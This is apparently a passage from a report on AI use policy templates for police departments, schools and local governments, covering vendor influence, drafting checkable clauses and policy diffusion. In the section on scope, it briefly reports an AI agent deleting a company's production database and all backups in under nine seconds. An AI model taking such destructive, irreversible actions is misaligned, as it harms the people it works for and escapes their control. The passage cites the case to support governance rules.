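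An author's interest can affect a template in several ways. The author may word a duty so loosely that nobody can breach it, or leave a subject out. The text may assume the organisation has already decided to use the product. Later versions may understate what a new law requires. A company that sells the product may also pay for the work. The quality of the evidence for these effects varies widely, and most of the good evidence is about police use of force, not AI.

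### Weak wording

Under *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision, police force is constitutional if it is "objectively reasonable" in the circumstances the officer knew. A department can set a stricter rule, such as banning shots at moving cars or requiring officers to try to calm people down before using force.

For their 2022 article, Eagly and Schwartz read Lexipol's policies on force together with its training material, blog posts and webinars. They found that its national policy stayed close to the constitutional minimum. The policy described shooting at a moving vehicle as "rarely effective" but allowed it when an officer reasonably believed there was no other reasonable way to avert the threat. Praet, the company's co-founder, told a webinar audience that one of Lexipol's "secret sauces" was that its policies rarely, if ever, used the word "shall".

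Stricter wording seems to change behaviour. New York's police department banned shooting at moving vehicles in 1972. Shooting incidents fell by a third within a year and fatal shootings by half within two years, and fewer officers were hurt. Other things may have changed in New York at the time, but police shootings also fell after Philadelphia and Miami introduced similar rules.

Lexipol argued that an officer will sometimes break a strict rule for a good reason, and that the breach will then hurt the officer and the department in court. Its customers worry about this too. Professional opinion was also divided. The Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders, recommended a ban on shooting at vehicles, while the International Association of Chiefs of Police opposed any change to the *Graham* standard. Lexipol could therefore have reached its position without any commercial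 motive. Eagly and Schwartz show that the text was lenient and that leniency suited a company selling protection from lawsuits, but they can't show that this commercial interest caused the leniency.

In its point-by-point rebuttal, Lexipol marks almost every disputed statement "Incorrect" and complains that the two scholars never contacted the company. It makes several specific points:

- Lexipol's policy has never authorised chokeholds that restrict breathing.
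- Since 2020 the policy has limited the carotid hold, which presses on the arteries in the neck, to cases where deadly force is allowed. Agencies that want to ban the hold can get wording for that.
- Officers must now consider and use non-violent techniques when time and circumstances permit, and must intervene when a colleague uses unreasonable force.
- In 2020 the company stopped using a white paper, first published in 2017, that had called it a "myth" that policies should require de-escalation.

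Eagly and Schwartz had already reported the change to the carotid hold and considered it modest. The new duty to use non-violent techniques is a better answer to their criticism, although "when time and circumstances permit" leaves officers a lot of discretion. On moving vehicles, Lexipol says that it issued an updated policy in August 2020, but not that it banned the practice.

Most likely, Lexipol's text was lenient in 2017 and moved some way towards the reformers after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. This is mildly encouraging, as it shows that a commercial author can change its position. But it took nationwide protests, and the wording of a chatbot policy is unlikely to provoke any.

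### Omitted subjects

Omissions are harder to spot than loose wording, because a reader has to think of the missing subject unprompted. Eagly and Schwartz examined three of Lexipol's Daily Training Bulletins on force. In one, officers approach a man who is swinging a baseball bat outside a bar. When the man rushes forward, an officer shoots him dead. The exercise question is whether the officers had a legal duty to try something less than deadly force first, and the answer given is no. The bulletin does not address whether they could have avoided the shooting by keeping their distance.

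Lexipol objects that these three exercises were handouts from a 2016 webinar and a tiny share of those it issues each year. The objection is fair, because nobody can tell from three exercises what the rest leave out. A better study would count how many exercises in a random sample from one year mention alternatives to force.

State guidance for schools is a better test, because Memon and colleagues read all 36 documents with the same checklist. Only 22% mention AI companion apps, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and 50% mention deepfakes. These gaps probably reflect the documents' age rather than capture by AI vendors, because most of the documents that do cover these subjects were issued or updated in 2026.

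None of the 36 documents names a teachers' union as an author or treats unions as having a stake in the policy, although the two largest American unions both argue that they should help to set it. An education department may prefer not to negotiate with a union, or it may not have thought of inviting one. No parents are credited as contributors either, though 83% of the documents address them as readers. Students contributed in five states. The drafters were mostly administrators and teachers, so there may have been nobody to raise the subjects that worry families.

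### Framing that presumes adoption

A template can discuss every risk carefully and still treat the main decision, whether to use AI, as already made. Memon and colleagues found that 86% of the state documents present AI as something students need for future jobs, often with words such as "urgent". The same proportion promote "personalised learning", usually without naming a product that provides it or citing evidence that it works. The documents give far less attention to who will do the extra work and what it will cost.

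The evidence does not show that TeachAI or its donors are to blame for the urgent tone of state guidance. Memon and colleagues did not test whether states that borrowed from TeachAI sound more urgent than states that did not. They think states took ideas from outside organisations more because they were short of time and expertise than because companies pressed them to. They also cite two other 2026 studies, by McCune and colleagues and by Rasheed, which both found that state guidance treats AI mainly as a risk to control. Guidance can call for urgent action and still focus on risk, for example by opening with the future of work and then listing dangers at length. North Carolina's guidance calls for urgent action but also tells districts to train all staff and students before spending money on tools.

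The National Policing Institute, a nonprofit, provides a clearer example. In April 2026 it held an invitation-only meeting in San Francisco, hosted by Microsoft, for leaders from 13 police agencies. The resulting brief calls for a national AI adoption strategy for law enforcement. Police leaders may have wanted one anyway, and the institute openly thanks Microsoft in the text. But a strategy for adopting AI is unlikely to help an agency decide whether to use it at all.

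One way to test a template for this kind of bias is to look for the clauses an organisation would need if it decided against a product. The GovAI Coalition's policy template covers prohibited uses and the steps for retiring an AI system. A template that explains how to get a tool approved, but not how to refuse one or switch it off, is written as if tools will always be approved.

### Control of updates

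Small organisations value updates to a template most and are least able to check them. After a legislature passes a law, the template author is usually the first to tell these organisations what it means. California's law on deadly force is the best-documented case.

In 2018 California legislators considered a bill, AB 931, that would have allowed police to use deadly force only when necessary to defend against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Praet called it "ill-conceived and dangerous" on Lexipol's website and urged officers of every rank to campaign against it. The bill failed. A successor, AB 392, passed in 2019 and took effect in January 2020. It kept the word "necessary", but legislators had removed the word's definition after opposition from law enforcement groups.

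Praet's law firm then sent an alert to Lexipol's California subscribers. It listed some amendments that "we were able to convince the Legislature to add" and assured subscribers that the old reasonableness standard remained intact. Eagly and Schwartz say they do not know how much influence the company had. They also point out that the legislature, the state's police training commission and advocacy groups all understood the law as a real restriction on police.

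Lexipol says in its reply that its policies incorporate all state law, including reforms. That may well be true of the policy text. But the reply has no entry on the two California bills, and the alert went to the police chiefs who relied on the company for the new wording. A chief who read both the alert and the new wording had good reason to tell officers that little had changed.

This is the strongest evidence of the five because it covers the whole sequence, in which an author took a public position on a bill, campaigned against it, and then advised thousands of readers on how to apply it. AI laws are likely to give authors the same opportunity. For example, if a state requires officers to disclose which parts of a report a chatbot wrote, somebody has to decide whether a corrected sentence still counts, and in most small departments that will be whoever sends the policy update.

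### Sponsorship

Lexipol also owns Police1, a news and training website for police officers, which it acquired in 2018. In 2026 Police1 made AI the theme of its programme for police leaders. Police1's *Shadow AI risks in policing* (2026) warns about officers who use public AI tools without approval, and recommends policy, training and clear limits. The page's data list the sponsor as Veritone, which sells AI software to police, including a tool that blurs faces and other personal details in body-camera footage. The advice suits both companies, because a department that follows it will want an approved product and a written policy.

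Another sponsored article, Police1's *AI in law enforcement*, is by Mike Ranalli, a Lexipol manager who also wrote several of the company's arguments against stricter rules on force. An advertisement for Lexipol's policy service appears above the article. Ranalli argues that a ban on AI is unlikely to succeed because officers already have the tools on their own phones, so leaders should govern its use instead. Police1's *Why blanket AI bans create more risk than they prevent* makes a similar argument. Police1 also offers leaders a free guide, *Governing AI in policing*, in exchange for their contact details, and says it will help them "lead adoption without losing control".

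The argument against bans is reasonable, whoever pays for it. The rest of Ranalli's article does little to promote AI. He warns that chatbots invent citations and may apply the wrong state's law, and that a mistake in a training document can go unnoticed for years until a lawsuit. Another article on Police1 tells departments to ask, before buying a system, who will be accountable when it gives a wrong result.

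The sponsorship is real and the advice leans towards managed use, but neither fact shows that Veritone or any other sponsor has influenced the AI policy that Lexipol sells. The Bozeman version of that policy, with its rules on accounts and checking, is not especially favourable to vendors. A researcher could look for an effect by comparing Lexipol's policy before and after the sponsorships began, or by comparing it with a template from an author without sponsors.

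Some technology firms also give customers a sample policy with the product. These firms have an obvious interest in what the policy says, so it deserves a closer reading, but there seems to be little systematic evidence about what these policies contain. The most likely problem is how they divide responsibility. "The officer must review every draft" places no duty on the vendor and leaves the officer to blame for a false report. A clause that required the vendor to publish its error rate, or let the department stop paying when errors passed a limit, would put some of the burden on the vendor. An adopter can mark each duty in the text as belonging to the user or the vendor. If all the duties fall on one side, it should look for another template.

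### Who borrows most

Research on model bills suggests which organisations are most exposed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings state legislators and companies together to draft model bills, which the legislators then introduce in their own states. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the use of these bills in a 2014 article and in his book *State Capture* (2019). He found that legislators relied on them more when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business.

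Interest groups often write model bills for legislators to copy. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity reported that, over eight years, state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 had become law. Industry groups wrote many of the models, and other interest groups wrote some too.

Small organisations are in the same position as legislators without staff, or a worse one, because a legislator's opponents will read the bill and it must pass a public vote, while a police chief with nine officers can adopt a template alone in an afternoon.

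The comparison with ALEC is limited because copied wording shows where a text came from, but not what would have happened without it. A legislator who already agreed with ALEC might have written much the same bill without its template. Town clerks also tend to borrow more for convenience than conviction, so the author's views may have more effect on them than on a legislator who sought out ALEC for its views. Testing this would take interviews about what adopters wanted before they found the template.

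### Safeguards and what they cost

A template author can adopt safeguards that reduce the risk of capture without giving up its funding, and an adopter can ask for them before it signs anything. Most of them cost little per adopter when spread over many adopters. In the earlier example, a template for 600 school districts takes 2,000 hours to write. If the author also spent 100 hours publishing its reasons, paid eight outsiders for 20 hours each to sit on the drafting panel, and paid an independent reviewer for 80 hours, that would add 340 hours, or 34 minutes per district. At $50 an hour, the extra work would cost $17,000, or about $28 per district.

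For each disputed clause, the template's author should publish the alternatives it considered and its reasons for rejecting them. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states, posts its drafts and prints an explanatory comment after most sections. Such records are the best protection against omitted subjects, because readers can see what the drafters discussed. They also create a legal risk, since a plaintiff could use them to show that a department knew about a stricter rule and chose a looser one. That gives the people affected a good reason to want these records, even if lawyers dislike them.

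The panel that drafts a template needs to include people the policy will affect. For a school template, that means parents and students. For a police template, it means a defence lawyer or someone who has been harmed by a false police report. These members need pay, an explanation of the technical terms, and enough seats that the professionals cannot outvote them every time. Including them slows drafting, but it only has to be done once for all the organisations that use the template. Lexipol's 2021 guide to involving residents in policy review leaves that work to each police department.

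Disclosing funding is the easiest safeguard, taking perhaps an hour a year. The first page of the template should name everyone who paid for the drafting, the events around it and the drafting organisation's general costs, along with any product the author sells. Government Technology did something like this when it reported San José's vote and noted that it hosts the coalition's annual summit. But disclosure does not improve the template itself, and most adopters will not know how much to discount the text. It works best when it prompts somebody to do an independent review.

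**Open licensing.** An open licence lets anyone, including a university or a rival supplier, correct a weak clause and republish the text without asking permission. The GovAI Coalition invites agencies to borrow and edit its templates. A commercial supplier cannot easily offer the same terms, because subscriptions pay for its updates and few customers would subscribe to a text they could download. Open texts also split into many versions, and a town may find one that has not been updated since 2024. The author should therefore date every version and keep the current one at a fixed address.

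**Competing templates.** Comparing a template with a second one is the easiest way to notice what the first leaves out. Writing the second would take another 2,000 hours in the example above, or three hours and 20 minutes per district. The drawback is that adopters choose which template wins. If one police template requires officers to disclose AI-written passages to the defence and another does not, some chiefs will choose the latter to avoid disclosure. Competition protects adopters from a bad author, but the people affected by the policies may also need a minimum standard in state law.

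**Independent review.** The reviewer should take no money from the author, its sponsors or any vendor whose product the policy covers, and should publish the review whatever it concludes. Few people understand AI, the law and the work of a small police department, and some of them already consult for vendors. A state agency, a university clinic or a pool of insurers could pay for the review. One review at launch is not enough, because the California case depended on what happened after the law changed. The reviewer should get each major update with the old and new wording side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a "must" has become a "should".

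## Writing clauses that can be followed and checked

Changing "must" to "should" weakens a rule because it changes what a supervisor can enforce. Lexipol's *Police Use of Force* defines "shall" as a mandatory action and "should" as a generally required or expected one, "absent a rational basis for failing to conform". An officer who ignores a "should" may avoid discipline by giving a plausible reason. Lexipol says its training bulletins teach officers that "should" generally means required, but a juror reading the policy in court will not have taken that training.

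An outsider can check whether staff followed a clause, even a year later, if the clause states who must do what, by when, and what record they must leave. Most clauses in current AI policies can't be checked this way, usually because they set no deadline and require no record.

Five texts show how drafters handle each part of a policy. Lexipol published a sample generative AI policy in 2024 for an imaginary "Anytown Police Department". The Future Policing Institute revised its own model in April 2024, and San Diego's civilian oversight body, the Commission on Police Practices, reprinted it with its *Policy Standing Committee Agenda* (2025). Milwaukee Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), policy 682 in its manual, took effect on 23 January 2026 and reuses much of Lexipol's wording. Blake (2026) reported in *Milwaukee Police Department considers use of generative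 AI* that the department was not yet using generative AI that September. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) is a model for the state's schools, which had to adopt an AI policy by July 2026. The GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) is for any public agency.

### Scope

Besides facial recognition and redaction software, Lexipol's policy excludes AI built into voice recognition, biometric access controls "or similar applications". Leaving these out is reasonable, because rules about checking a chatbot's draft are of little use to a detective looking at a list of possible faces, and Lexipol publishes other policies on particular technologies. But the clause does not name the policies that cover the excluded tools. A subscriber may find one elsewhere in the manual, but a town that copies only the sample gets no rules for those tools.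 Its chief can truthfully tell the council that the department has an AI policy, even if no rule covers the software that could lead officers to arrest the wrong person.

Something similar happened in Milwaukee. Instruction 682 omits Lexipol's list of exclusions and in places refers to "AI systems" generally, so a reader could argue that it covers facial recognition. Yet in February 2026, weeks after it took effect, police leaders told the city's Fire and Police Commission that officers were still using facial recognition while a separate policy on it was unfinished. More than 60 residents attended the meeting, and the chief banned the technology within a day, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

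Some of Milwaukee's prohibitions also apply to the wrong technology. Officers may not use generative AI to categorise people by race or religion, or to conduct surveillance without legal authority. The tools best suited to these tasks are cameras and matching software, which are not generative.

The GovAI Coalition avoids such gaps by covering every AI system an agency deploys, but it defines "AI system" in two different ways. The opening section defines it as anything that runs wholly or partly on AI. The glossary defines it as any system or process that automatically generates outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which could include a spreadsheet that forecasts water use. Every AI system needs a risk review, so a town would have to either take the glossary literally and review such spreadsheets or decide for itself which systems to review.

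Ohio defines generative AI as internet-based programs that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This sensibly leaves out grammar suggestions in a word processor, but it also leaves out a model that runs on a teacher's laptop without a connection. That gap does less harm because most of the policy applies to a wider class of "AI tools".

None of the five texts has a rule for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or changing files. A rule that staff must check an output before using it does not help when an agent's action takes effect before anyone can review it. *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), an article on Coates' Canons, a local government law blog at the University of North Carolina, recommends that a policy specify whether agents may run on government devices and what they may do there. It gives the example of an agent that deleted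 a company's production database and all the backups in under nine seconds.

The San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026) handles exclusions best. It bans generative AI unless a department directive allows it, but does not stop officers from using tools with AI components that are approved under the city's surveillance ordinance. Readers who find that a tool is outside the order therefore know which rule to check instead. A template author can likewise name the rule that covers each excluded tool. If no such rule exists, the tool should stay in scope.

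### Approved tools

Ohio's rule on approval is "Use of tools that have not been approved is not permitted." A teacher can follow it only if somebody decides which tools to approve and publishes the list. The model policy adds that approved tools "should be clearly communicated" but doesn't assign anyone to do this.

Lexipol's clause is better. It requires the agency head or a designee to approve every generative AI system, its acceptable uses and the people who may use it before anyone uses it. The AI coordinator keeps a list. Milwaukee rewrote the approval requirement so that the chief approves the "acceptable use and authorized user group" for AI systems, but no longer has to approve the systems themselves. The department probably dropped that part by accident while editing the sentence.

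The Future Policing Institute's model policy relies more on approving people. Only members with department training may use generative AI for work, unless a supervisor makes an exception or there is a "clear exigent circumstance", meaning an emergency. An untrained officer seems unlikely to need a chatbot in an emergency, and the policy does not require the officer to report the exception afterwards. The GovAI Coalition's emergency clause fully passes the test, because the employee must get documented approval from the department's director before using the tool, and the department must send the case to the chief AI officer for review within 30 days.

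Lists of approved tools go out of date faster than anything else in a policy. The City of Dripping Springs' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), which follows the coalition's model, puts its permitted and prohibited platforms in appendices, along with a form for requesting a new one. The coalition also offers an optional clause under which an agency that blocks a chatbot redirects staff to a page of approved alternatives. This is a good idea, since staff who are offered no alternative may use their phones instead.

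The coalition's policy also lists prohibited uses, most of them in square brackets for the adopter to keep or delete. In its slides, the GovAI Coalition (2025) advises agencies to confirm that no department is already using AI in a given way before they prohibit it. This keeps an agency from adopting a rule it is already breaking, but it also means the list will rarely stop a current use, so a council should ask which uses staff removed and why.

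### Barred inputs

Lexipol has two clauses on confidential material, one stricter than the other. Under the stricter clause, officers "shall not" put work-related data into a publicly available system unless the chief has approved it, which covers the worst case, a free chatbot. Under the weaker clause, information that is not public "should not" go into a generative AI system without contractual safeguards. An officer with a rational basis for doing so could therefore put an informant's details into an approved system whose contract does not protect them.

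Milwaukee kept both clauses and added an outright ban on uploading personal, criminal justice or health information to public platforms unless a contract protects it. The Future Policing Institute's model policy lists specific items, such as dates of birth, driver's licence numbers and home addresses, which is easier to follow than "protected information". However, the same clause mistakenly refers to "AGI tools". AGI usually means artificial general intelligence, and the model policy's own term for generative AI is "GAI". The intention is obvious, but an officer's lawyer might still use the error to argue that the clause doesn't cover generative AI.

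Ohio's privacy section includes the clause "AI tools should only access, store, or process data that is necessary". Its subject is the tool, so it puts no duty on the teacher who uploads a class list. The GovAI Coalition's policy has a general principle of protecting personal information but doesn't list the information that users must not enter into AI tools, so an organisation that adopts the policy has to put that list in its manual.

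Police departments can't fill such a gap by pointing to a federal rule, because the FBI's security policy for criminal justice information, updated in June 2026, contains no rule on generative AI. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, also found no rule on unapproved AI from any state office that covered local police. Washington's state police bar unauthorised AI applications from their devices, but that rule may not cover an officer's own phone. The Future Policing Institute's whole policy applies to personal devices whenever the officer is doing department work, and other policies should too.

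### Human review

In Lexipol's text, AI-generated content "shall be thoroughly reviewed prior to use". The clause does not identify the reviewer or define "thoroughly". The text then lists steps that officers "should" take, including finding independent sources and looking for bias. In advertising an April 2026 webinar, Lexipol (2026) promised guidance beyond "all AI outputs must be reviewed by a human", so the company evidently knows that this rule alone is not enough.

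A drafter can repair such a clause one piece at a time. This example is for police reports that AI drafts from body-camera recordings.

| Piece added | Clause |
|---|---|
| None | Outputs must be reviewed. |
| Who | The officer who signs a report must review any part that AI wrote. |
| What | The officer who signs a report must compare every factual statement that AI wrote with the video or the officer's own notes, and correct or delete anything they do not support. |
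| By when | The same, "before sending the report to a supervisor". |
| Record | The same, plus: "The officer must save the unedited AI draft with the report, and enter which video or notes they used and when they finished." |

Naming the officer mostly means removing the passive voice, which lets a drafter impose a duty without saying who must carry it out. Replacing "review" with "compare" helps most, because an officer can reread a fluent paragraph, find it convincing and honestly report having reviewed it without comparing it with anything.

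The new clause also makes it easier to estimate how much time compliance takes. If an officer writes four AI-assisted reports in a shift and each comparison takes ten minutes, the comparisons take 40 minutes. Before buying the software, the department should check whether it saves at least that much time.

Even the final version proves only that the officer filled in the record, not that they watched the video. The saved draft helps because if an officer's final reports match the drafts word for word for three months, the sergeant has a reason to ask about it. The draft may also end up with a defence lawyer. Some chiefs will dislike that, but it is a fairly good reason to keep the draft.

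Not every clause needs all four parts. For example, a ban on entering witnesses' names needs no deadline because it applies at all times, and its record can be the software's own log.

Milwaukee requires a person to verify information from an AI system before officers take law enforcement action on it, and the system's operators must have authority to override it. The Future Policing Institute's model policy reduces how much AI-written text there is to review. Under it, officers should use AI only for the introduction and background of memos and staff reports, and write the parts about a particular person or place themselves. They also need department approval to use AI for seven kinds of document, including reports that could end up in court and reports on missing persons.

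### Disclosure

Milwaukee's instruction states the same duty twice. Under the heading "Transparency", members "must indicate when they are employing generative AI tools". In a later section that repeats Lexipol's wording, they "should" put a statement in the final document. An officer who leaves out the statement may have broken one clause but not the other. This looks like the result of merging two sources, and it's worth checking any merged draft for repeated duties.

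The Future Policing Institute's model policy requires officers to disclose AI use to the supervisor who reviews the document and, if the report becomes part of a court case, to the prosecutor or the city's lawyer. It does not require a note on the report itself, so a defendant depends on the prosecutor to pass the information on.

The institute's model is more demanding with the public. A supervisor who accepts a complaint about an officer must ask whether AI helped to write it, even if it is handwritten, unless the complainant wrote it in front of the supervisor. Investigators must then assess whether the wording and tone suggest AI. They may not criticise the complainant for using it, and asking is reasonable because a chatbot may have added something the complainant didn't mean. But a resident with poor English might well take the question as an accusation, and the model doesn't require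 investigators to check officers' reports for signs of AI.

Coates' Canons doubts that general disclosure rules work. An employee may get an idea from AI and write everything themselves, or use dozens of prompts to produce one page, and a vague rule doesn't make clear whether either use must be disclosed. Local governments also do not usually require staff to declare other software. This argument is persuasive for a memo about parking but much weaker for a police report, because a court may treat the words as the officer's own recollection.

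A template can therefore limit the duty to documents that affect someone's rights, set a threshold such as "any sentence that AI wrote, even if the officer later edited it", and supply the exact statement to add, as Bozeman's policy does. Some states now have laws on AI-written police reports, so the author should check the statement against each state's law.

### Record keeping

Lexipol makes the AI coordinator responsible for procedures on releasing AI records to the defence and the public. Its clause refers to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the defendant. Milwaukee's list of the coordinator's duties follows Lexipol's closely but has no such clause.

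After a five-month wait and a threat to sue, the American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin learned that the Milwaukee police did not track facial recognition requests in individual investigations. It then looked at 16 cases that the department had cited in presentations to the city. The Wisconsin Examiner reported that in a handful of them, the police reports did not mention facial recognition. By February the department was logging its searches, but the log went back only to 2024. The department's ban on facial recognition can't recreate the missing records, and cases involving the technology were still in the courts in September, according to Blake (2026), *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*.

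The GovAI Coalition requires staff to follow "all current procedures for records retention and disclosure". This wording is safe but not much help to a clerk whose procedures predate chatbots. The Coates' Canons blog notes more specifically that under North Carolina law, prompts and answers are public records when an official uses AI for public business. Logs from a free chatbot may exist only in the employee's personal account, so the blog recommends requiring work accounts. That clause is easy to check because the IT department can see the accounts.

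### Responsibility, consequences and review dates

| Text | Who is responsible | Consequence of a breach | Review of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexipol | AI coordinator with 13 listed duties | None in this policy | Coordinator proposes updates "as needed" |
| Future Policing Institute | User, supervisor and chief | Standard disciplinary procedures | "as frequently as necessary" |
| Milwaukee | AI coordinator and committee | Misuse "can" violate department policies | No date, though the committee meets "at least bi-annually" |
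| Ohio | District and its AI workgroup | Existing discipline rules for bullying; the district writes its own for cheating | "reviewed often" |
| GovAI Coalition | Seven officers or offices | Discipline up to dismissal; contract claims against vendors | No date, but departments check compliance at least once a year |

A small organisation will find the second column hardest. A town with one clerk has no chief privacy officer or chief information security officer, although the coalition notes in its slides that one person can hold several roles. Lexipol suggests that the coordinator could be someone from IT, and advises departments to get legal and technical advice before changing the coordinator's duties. One of those duties is to ensure that each AI system "undergoes additional training" as necessary, which a police sergeant can't do with ChatGPT.

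Milwaukee added an even harder duty, that its audits "must" ensure the data used to train each system is diverse and representative of the city's population. The companies that build these systems rarely let customers inspect the training data, so the department will probably be in breach as soon as it adopts a major product. Before writing "must", a drafter should ask how someone would carry out the duty. In this case, the department could refuse to buy from vendors that don't supply test results for different groups.

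Lexipol's policy has no clause on consequences because the rest of its manual covers discipline, which works as long as the adopter has the whole manual. An organisation also needs a rule before it can impose consequences for breaking it. *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (Axios, 2025) describes a sergeant who faced a complaint about using tools like ChatGPT for emails and internal reports. The watchdog cleared the sergeant and urged the department, which had no AI policy of its own, to write one.

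Four of the five texts set no fixed interval for any check other than a committee's meetings, and Milwaukee's "bi-annually" could leave some readers unsure whether it means twice a year or every two years. According to the Sherwood Police Advisory Board's *Meeting Agenda* (2024), a member of this Oregon board asked whether "periodic", in a training clause of the town's manual, should read "annually". The chief replied that it would default to annual, but an officer who reads only the manual would not know that. Lexipol acknowledges the same weakness in its guide for California agencies seeking accreditation, where it notes that the standard requires ethics training at least every two years and that its own policy does not.

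The Town of Grand Lake, Colorado's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy* (2026) has a box on its first page that gives the date of the last review, the interval until the next one ("annually"), and the policy's owner, the town manager. A specific date for the next review would be better, since the manager could put it in a calendar.

### Detailed rules or broad principles

In a note for chiefs, Lexipol says its policy "deliberately offers a general framework" because the technology keeps changing. Detailed rules become outdated. The Future Policing Institute's examples of language models include LLaMA2 and Mistral 7B, which few officers will recognise in 2026. Each correction to a school policy may need a board vote, and small organisations are the least likely to make these corrections. Breaking a detailed rule can also hurt a department in court, as Lexipol argued about strict rules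 on force.

Principles suit adopters that have someone to interpret them. Lexipol's framework leaves the coordinator to write "procedures for editing and fact-checking output", which is the hardest part of the policy and what a nine-officer department bought a template to avoid writing. Many departments will skip it and end up with a policy that commits them to careful checking without describing how to do it.

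Length is a poor guide to whether a policy has enough detail. Coates' Canons asked ChatGPT for a local government AI policy and got 28 sections, many of them redundant. San Diego's order states its main rule in one sentence, from which an officer can tell that any use of AI is prohibited unless a directive permits it.

For small adopters, the best arrangement is probably a short main policy with firm duties and a default rule for anything it does not mention, plus full procedures for the one or two riskiest tasks. Product names and types of data can go in an appendix that the chief or superintendent may change without a vote. But the appendix then holds much of the real policy and gets less public scrutiny. The board could keep control by requiring a vote to remove a ban, while letting staff add one at any time.

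### Testing the draft on cases

Drafters know what they meant, so they are bad at spotting ambiguity in their own text. One remedy is to apply the draft to short, invented cases and check whether it settles them. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, did this with the published rules of 20 Australian universities on students' use of generative AI.

Poudyal wrote 15 cases. Twelve combined four uses of AI (an outline, rewritten language, one paragraph, and most of a first draft) with three kinds of disclosure (full, none and false). The other three covered a search for sources that the student then verified, invented references, and an outline for an assignment that explicitly banned AI. Poudyal applied the cases to 20 universities, classified the 300 combinations with help from an AI agent, and personally checked the 201 that looked ambiguous or otherwise needed verification.

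Of the 300 combinations, 120 (40%) were clearly prohibited, 97 (32.3%) were potential breaches, 27 (9%) were permitted with conditions and 56 (18.7%) were indeterminate, meaning the documents supported no answer. None was clearly permitted, but that category required unconditional permission, which universities seldom give.

The results for individual cases are more useful to a drafter. All 20 universities gave the same answer when the assignment banned AI, but 16 gave none when a student used AI to find sources and then checked them. Rules written for finished text gave little guidance on the work that comes before it. Eleven universities clearly prohibited invented references and eight treated them as a potential breach, mostly under old rules against fabrication, so a broad principle can work well when people already know what it means.

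A default rule made a large difference. At both Curtin University and RMIT University, the binding rules did not mention generative AI, so students had to rely on guidance. Curtin's guidance required written permission unless students were told otherwise, and only one of its 15 cases was indeterminate. RMIT referred students to their course requirements but had no rule for courses without any, and ten of its cases were indeterminate. A policy can leave decisions to a teacher or sergeant if it also covers what happens when that person has not decided.

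The overall percentages are less reliable. A second person, working without AI, classified 75 of the combinations and agreed with Poudyal on 43 (57.3%). Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.395, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In ten of the 32 disagreements, Poudyal classified the case as indeterminate and the second coder classified it as permitted with conditions. The overall percentages could change if the second coder's changes in the sample held across all 300 combinations.

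| Classification | Poudyal | Rough share with the second coder's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly permitted | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted with conditions | 9% | 22% |
| Potential breach | 32% | 19% |
| Clearly prohibited | 40% | 51% |
| Indeterminate | 19% | 8% |

Either way, most of the cases were prohibited or doubtful. But the share of cases with no answer could be less than half the headline figure. Some of the disagreement may come from the five categories rather than the universities' wording. Still, if two careful readers with a codebook disagree this often, a student working to a deadline will struggle too.

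The method tests what a text supports. It can't show whether students obey the rule, whether universities enforce it or whether it is a good rule, so a badly chosen ban can still score perfectly. The score also depends on the cases, and an author who writes only easy ones will get a reassuring result. Poudyal compared many universities' rules on the same cases, whereas a template author needs to know whether many future readers of one text will agree.

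Before releasing a template, the author can test whether readers apply its clauses the same way. Four readers who did not help with the drafting each judge the same twelve cases, which takes four hours of their combined time at five minutes a case. They should include people who will have to follow the policy, such as patrol officers or teachers. Working separately, each reader decides whether the conduct is allowed, forbidden or unclear, and marks the clause that led to that answer. The author then rewrites any clause on which the readers split or could not decide. Readers who agree but cite different clauses have probably found a duplicate.

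The Future Policing Institute's model leaves unclear whether an officer may use AI for the report when a resident reports a stolen bicycle, gives her name and has no idea who took it. One section bans AI for any crime report that names a victim. Another allows a trained officer to use it, if a supervisor agrees, for a minor crime with no named suspect, no leads and no likely court case. The ban exempts uses that the department has approved, but the model doesn't specify whether the supervisor's agreement counts as approval. Bicycle thefts are common enough that an officer would face this question within weeks, and one more sentence in the draft would settle it.

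## How template texts spread

Organisations may adopt a template for reasons that have little to do with its quality. A police chief may adopt a text because it worked in the next county, because a bigger county uses it, or because an insurer asked for a policy. Political scientists have studied such influences since the 1960s in research on policy diffusion. Most of their evidence is about American states and large cities, so applying it to a nine-officer police department takes some guesswork.

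### Leaders and followers

Much of this research goes back to a 1969 article by the political scientist Jack Walker on how quickly American states adopt new programmes. According to Boehmke and Skinner (2012), Walker built on work about how farmers took up new technology, and argued that a state's first adoption of a policy matters at least as much as later changes to it. Student notes archived as Wikisum's *Walker* describe his "tree" model, in which a few states lead their regions and the others follow. Wealthy states and those with close party competition tended to adopt early.

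If towns behave like Walker's states, a small, poor town will adopt late and copy the leading city nearby, so a template author could concentrate on persuading that city. But Virginia Gray, another political scientist, objected in 1973 that Walker had treated innovativeness as a fixed trait. She looked at each issue separately and found that a state could lead on one and lag on another, so the city that led on body cameras may not lead on chatbots. According to Wikisum's summary, Gray also presented evidence that states became more willing to adopt a policy as more states adopted it.

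### Four reasons to follow another city

Knowing who goes first does not explain why anyone follows. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, separated four mechanisms:

- **Learning.** Officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it if it succeeded.
- **Competition.** Officials consider what their neighbours' choices will cost them. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town.
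- **Imitation.** Officials copy a government they want to resemble, without much thought for the policy's effects.
- **Coercion.** A higher level of government pushes local officials towards a policy or stops them from adopting one.

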